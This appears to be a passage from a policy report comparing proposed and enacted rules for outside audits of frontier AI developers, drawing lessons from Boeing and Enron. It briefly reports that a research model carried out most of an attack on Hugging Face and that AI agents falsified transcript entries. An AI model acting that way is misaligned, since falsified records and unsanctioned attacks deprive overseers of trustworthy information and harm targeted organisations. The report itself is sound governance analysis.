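The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and they promise to have independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own tests. A company can skip this outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through a full risk assessment. It can also skip it if the company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the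 extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could matter a lot, because evaluators are scarce and sometimes turn work down, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. A company might offer poor terms, attract no evaluators, and then rely on the exception, although inviting them two weeks before a launch would be unlikely to count as an early search.

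Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine the developer.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets AI developers decide whether to use outside review. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains their approach to using third parties, and must report how far outsiders took part in assessing each new model. A company could apparently comply by reporting that it used no outsiders. But it must follow its own framework, so the state can fine it if it promises outside review there and breaks that promise.

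New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes similar duties to disclose safety information and report incidents, and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but doesn't mention an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York does require a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify.

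Illinois passed the strictest of the three state laws, SB 315, in July 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest. They must assess the company's internal controls and judge whether it has substantially complied with the law. *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), also from National Law Review, differs on whether state officials receive the full audit report or only the redacted one. Officials who see only the redacted version can't judge whether the company removed too much.

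The table compares these laws with the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; the code is voluntary | In force | Takes effect January 2027 | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 | Not law |
| Main companies covered | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Large frontier developers | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers, with duties that increase with revenue and AI spending |
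| Is outside review compulsory? | Not under the Act; code signatories promise it, with exceptions | No | Sources differ on a one-off audit | Yes, every year | Yes, every year; continuous for the largest |
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The developer; the Commission can also appoint experts | The developer, if it uses one | The developer | The developer | The developer; the largest must choose a licensed body |
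| Access | "Appropriate" access under the code; the Commission can demand access | No guarantee | No general guarantee | Auditors must assess internal controls, which implies seeing private records | Unredacted records, systems and staff, as reasonably necessary |
| What the company must publish | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to address risk | Its framework and a report on each new model | Safety disclosures | Audit summary and redacted report | Audit summary and redacted report, with reasons for redactions |
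| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day for audit and reporting duties; $10 million for violating an emergency order |

This kind of audit is limited because the company writes much of the framework that the auditor checks, so a company with a vague framework can pass easily. Leading developers have already weakened some of their safety promises. Illinois would let them do so again if they published the change within 30 days and gave a reason.

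### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its promise of outside assessment is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to develop standards at regular meetings among themselves. A company could therefore keep its pledge by giving METR broad access to its offices or by paying a consultancy for a narrow review. It would face no legal penalty if it did neither.

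The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace this pledge with legal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. It has two main tiers, both based on the previous three years:

- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework.
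- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, or IVO, to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

An IVO would be a private body with a licence from the Commerce Department. To get one, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. The review would then work as follows:

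1. The developer gives the IVO access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The IVO must describe any material limits on its access in its report.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to say whether this is adequate.
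4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Officials can ask for a review of redactions that they think go too far.

The second step would be a big improvement on current practice, because a developer couldn't delay or soften a report before officials saw it. The review would also cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

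If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only if there is a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

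For less urgent problems, the bill is much weaker. It requires the developer to respond to the IVO's recommendations but doesn't directly order it to carry them out. Unless later regulations required more, a company could submit all its paperwork on time and still do little. Revisions that Trahan outlined on November 19 would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards.

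The standard is also hard to apply. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would have to compare, say, faster medical research with a small chance of a disaster that kills thousands of people. That comparison is partly a political choice, so even an IVO with perfect access wouldn't know how to make it.

As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says this clause targets laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. It could therefore cancel Illinois's audits before the first one took place. Trahan's November outline would instead let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

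The bill's prospects are uncertain. Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December 1 he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, so Trahan will probably have to reintroduce hers, but with a friendlier majority, because Democrats won both houses in November.

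### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic supported Illinois's audit law and sent representatives to the signing. But in the autumn it privately circulated a federal bill that would have overridden state rules on outside audits. The draft reached Politico, and BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes its terms.

Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers, who could pay them directly as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the department. To suspend the model, officials would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they could suspend it themselves.

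Critics disagreed about how bad the draft was. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collected several responses. Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because officials would have less power to write rules and stop models. However, he preferred Anthropic's draft for giving evaluators better access to information and keeping them on continuously.

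The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, had already proposed overriding state audit laws before Anthropic's draft did. But Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the draft contradicts that position. That depends on whether the draft counts as a strong federal law. Bullock gave it some credit but still thought it weaker than the main alternative.

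Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft was a translation of the company's existing proposals, prepared for a few congressional offices, and that some members of Congress would not support a bill that left states unconstrained. He promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also defended the role of judges, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. Anthropic had recently faced such a halt, when the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

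thezvi answered that a mistake with frontier AI could be irreversible, so officials should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He added that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information from inside it. Cimino acknowledged the problem of "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for a reviewer who will go easy on it, and said that Anthropic was still considering how to prevent it. That is a serious gap in a bill that relies on evaluators to raise the alarm.

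### Inspectors, licensed verifiers or the market?

Lawmakers could assign outside review to government inspectors or to licensed private bodies such as independent verification organizations (IVOs). They could also leave review voluntary and rely on insurers and customers to demand it. Aviation and financial auditing have tried versions of all three approaches, and each has failed at times.

#### Government inspectors

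Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act comes closest to full inspection. It would require high-risk systems to be tested in isolated government facilities before release and let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns. Representative Josh Gottheimer also wants compulsory government review and has said that outside audits alone are not enough, according to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.

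The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch, because there are only about five frontier developers to cover. But it also criticises a plan that would require the US government's testing centre to evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement's force would depend on whether the centre had enough staff to finish on time.

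The Boeing 737 MAX shows that inspectors can fail even when they have the power to block a product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could refuse to certify an aircraft, but it delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. The plane's manuals didn't mention the software. Two crashes of the plane, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

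AI inspectors could face the same difficulty. Companies know far more about their models than officials do, and a short-staffed agency would be tempted to let the companies do the testing. The American centre has a further problem, because its officials have been asked to report informally to the White House.

#### Licensed private verifiers

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), two supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue for IVOs. The public knew about the summer's hacking incidents mainly because the companies chose to disclose them, and no independent institution was responsible for finding them. Licensing would create steady demand for verifiers, which should attract engineers and security researchers who now work mostly for developers. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this model.

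Financial auditing is the obvious precedent, and its worst failures came from fully licensed firms. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, so an honest audit could have cost Andersen both sets of fees.

Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of the board, instead of management, responsible for hiring the auditor, and set up a regulator to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their auditors, though, and serious failures still happen. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade.

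The FRONTIER Act applies some of these lessons. It would bar a developer and the auditor who checks its compliance from having a financial interest in each other. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, which helps sell Anthropic's models, could audit Anthropic. For IVOs, the bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department.

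Unlike Enron's investors, who could sue Andersen, victims of an AI catastrophe could hardly ever sue an IVO. The bill protects IVOs from such claims unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, and victims would need clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, a small nonprofit might refuse the work because one lawsuit could destroy it. But the protection also removes a reason to be careful. The main remaining threat is that an IVO could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

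Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the bill would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The Hugging Face investigation supports the point about records, because some transcripts had missing parts and agents had falsified entries in others. A verifier who reports twice a year needs logs that neither the company nor its agents can change undetected.

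#### Insurers and customers

Under a voluntary system, an insurer might refuse to cover a developer that hasn't had an outside review, or a hospital might refuse to buy its model. Such a system would need no new agency, and buyers could insist on better methods as soon as evaluators developed them.

Insurers can't yet do much of this because, as Freedman and Hadfield point out, they have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk. Freedman and Hadfield expect compulsory verification to make an insurance market possible. If they are right, insurance can't substitute for a mandate at the start. Insurers also cap payouts, so they have little reason to price disaster losses above the cap.

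Customers may even give a company reasons to neglect safety. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training to fly the 737 MAX. Southwest wanted to save on training, which gave Boeing a reason to play down anything new that pilots would have to learn. A company that buys an AI model will care whether the model works reliably, but may not pay more to reduce a risk that falls mostly on other people.

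Legal liability could strengthen the voluntary approach by making developers pay for severe harm to outsiders. The Institute for Security and Technology wants such liability as a backstop, with no blanket protection for companies that follow the rules. Liability works best for harms that a company could afford to compensate, so compulsory review is easier to justify for disasters that would bankrupt the company.

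### Objections to a mandate

Many people doubt that evaluators know how to do what a law would require. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. In Illinois, the industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

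This objection is stronger against some reviews than others. An auditor can check fairly objectively whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept its monitoring switched on and reported incidents on time. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, which is much harder. Supporters can point out that financial auditing also began with immature methods. In the 1930s, American law made audits compulsory for companies selling shares to the public, but the profession didn't adopt general auditing standards until the late 1940s. The bill would let officials revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete. An early mandate could still do harm if the public took a passing result as proof of safety, so reports would need to state what the reviewers couldn't establish.

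There may also be too few reviewers. Freedman told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. amuseonx compares the risk to a city where only three firms are allowed to inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, so the shortage works as a ban.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. Developers would have to hire an IVO starting a year after Commerce licensed the first one with capacity to take on the work. An IVO could subcontract specialised tests to a group such as SecureBio, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs. There are so few very large developers that a handful of competent IVOs might be enough. But a small market makes it hard to punish a bad verifier. When Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, the number of global accounting firms able to audit the largest companies fell from five to four, and regulators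 have since had reason to avoid losing another.

A mandate could also give captured reviewers official standing. Lawmakers can't remove reviewers' personal ties to the companies, but they can change who hires and pays the reviewers. The pollution experiment in Gujarat suggests that assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would help. Neither Illinois's law nor the FRONTIER Act does this. Both let developers choose their reviewers, so developers could still shop for lenient ones.

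Cost to smaller firms is a weaker objection to the audits themselves, because the thresholds exclude most small firms. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Even $600,000 is less than 0.2% of the average yearly AI spending of a developer that barely qualifies as "large" under the FRONTIER Act. Delays could cost more than the audit fee, especially if a company had to wait for a reviewer before launching a product, but neither Illinois's law nor the FRONTIER Act requires a reviewer's approval before each release.

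Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a December debate that inconsistent state requirements are especially expensive for smaller companies and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress could provide consistency by writing the strongest state protections into national law.
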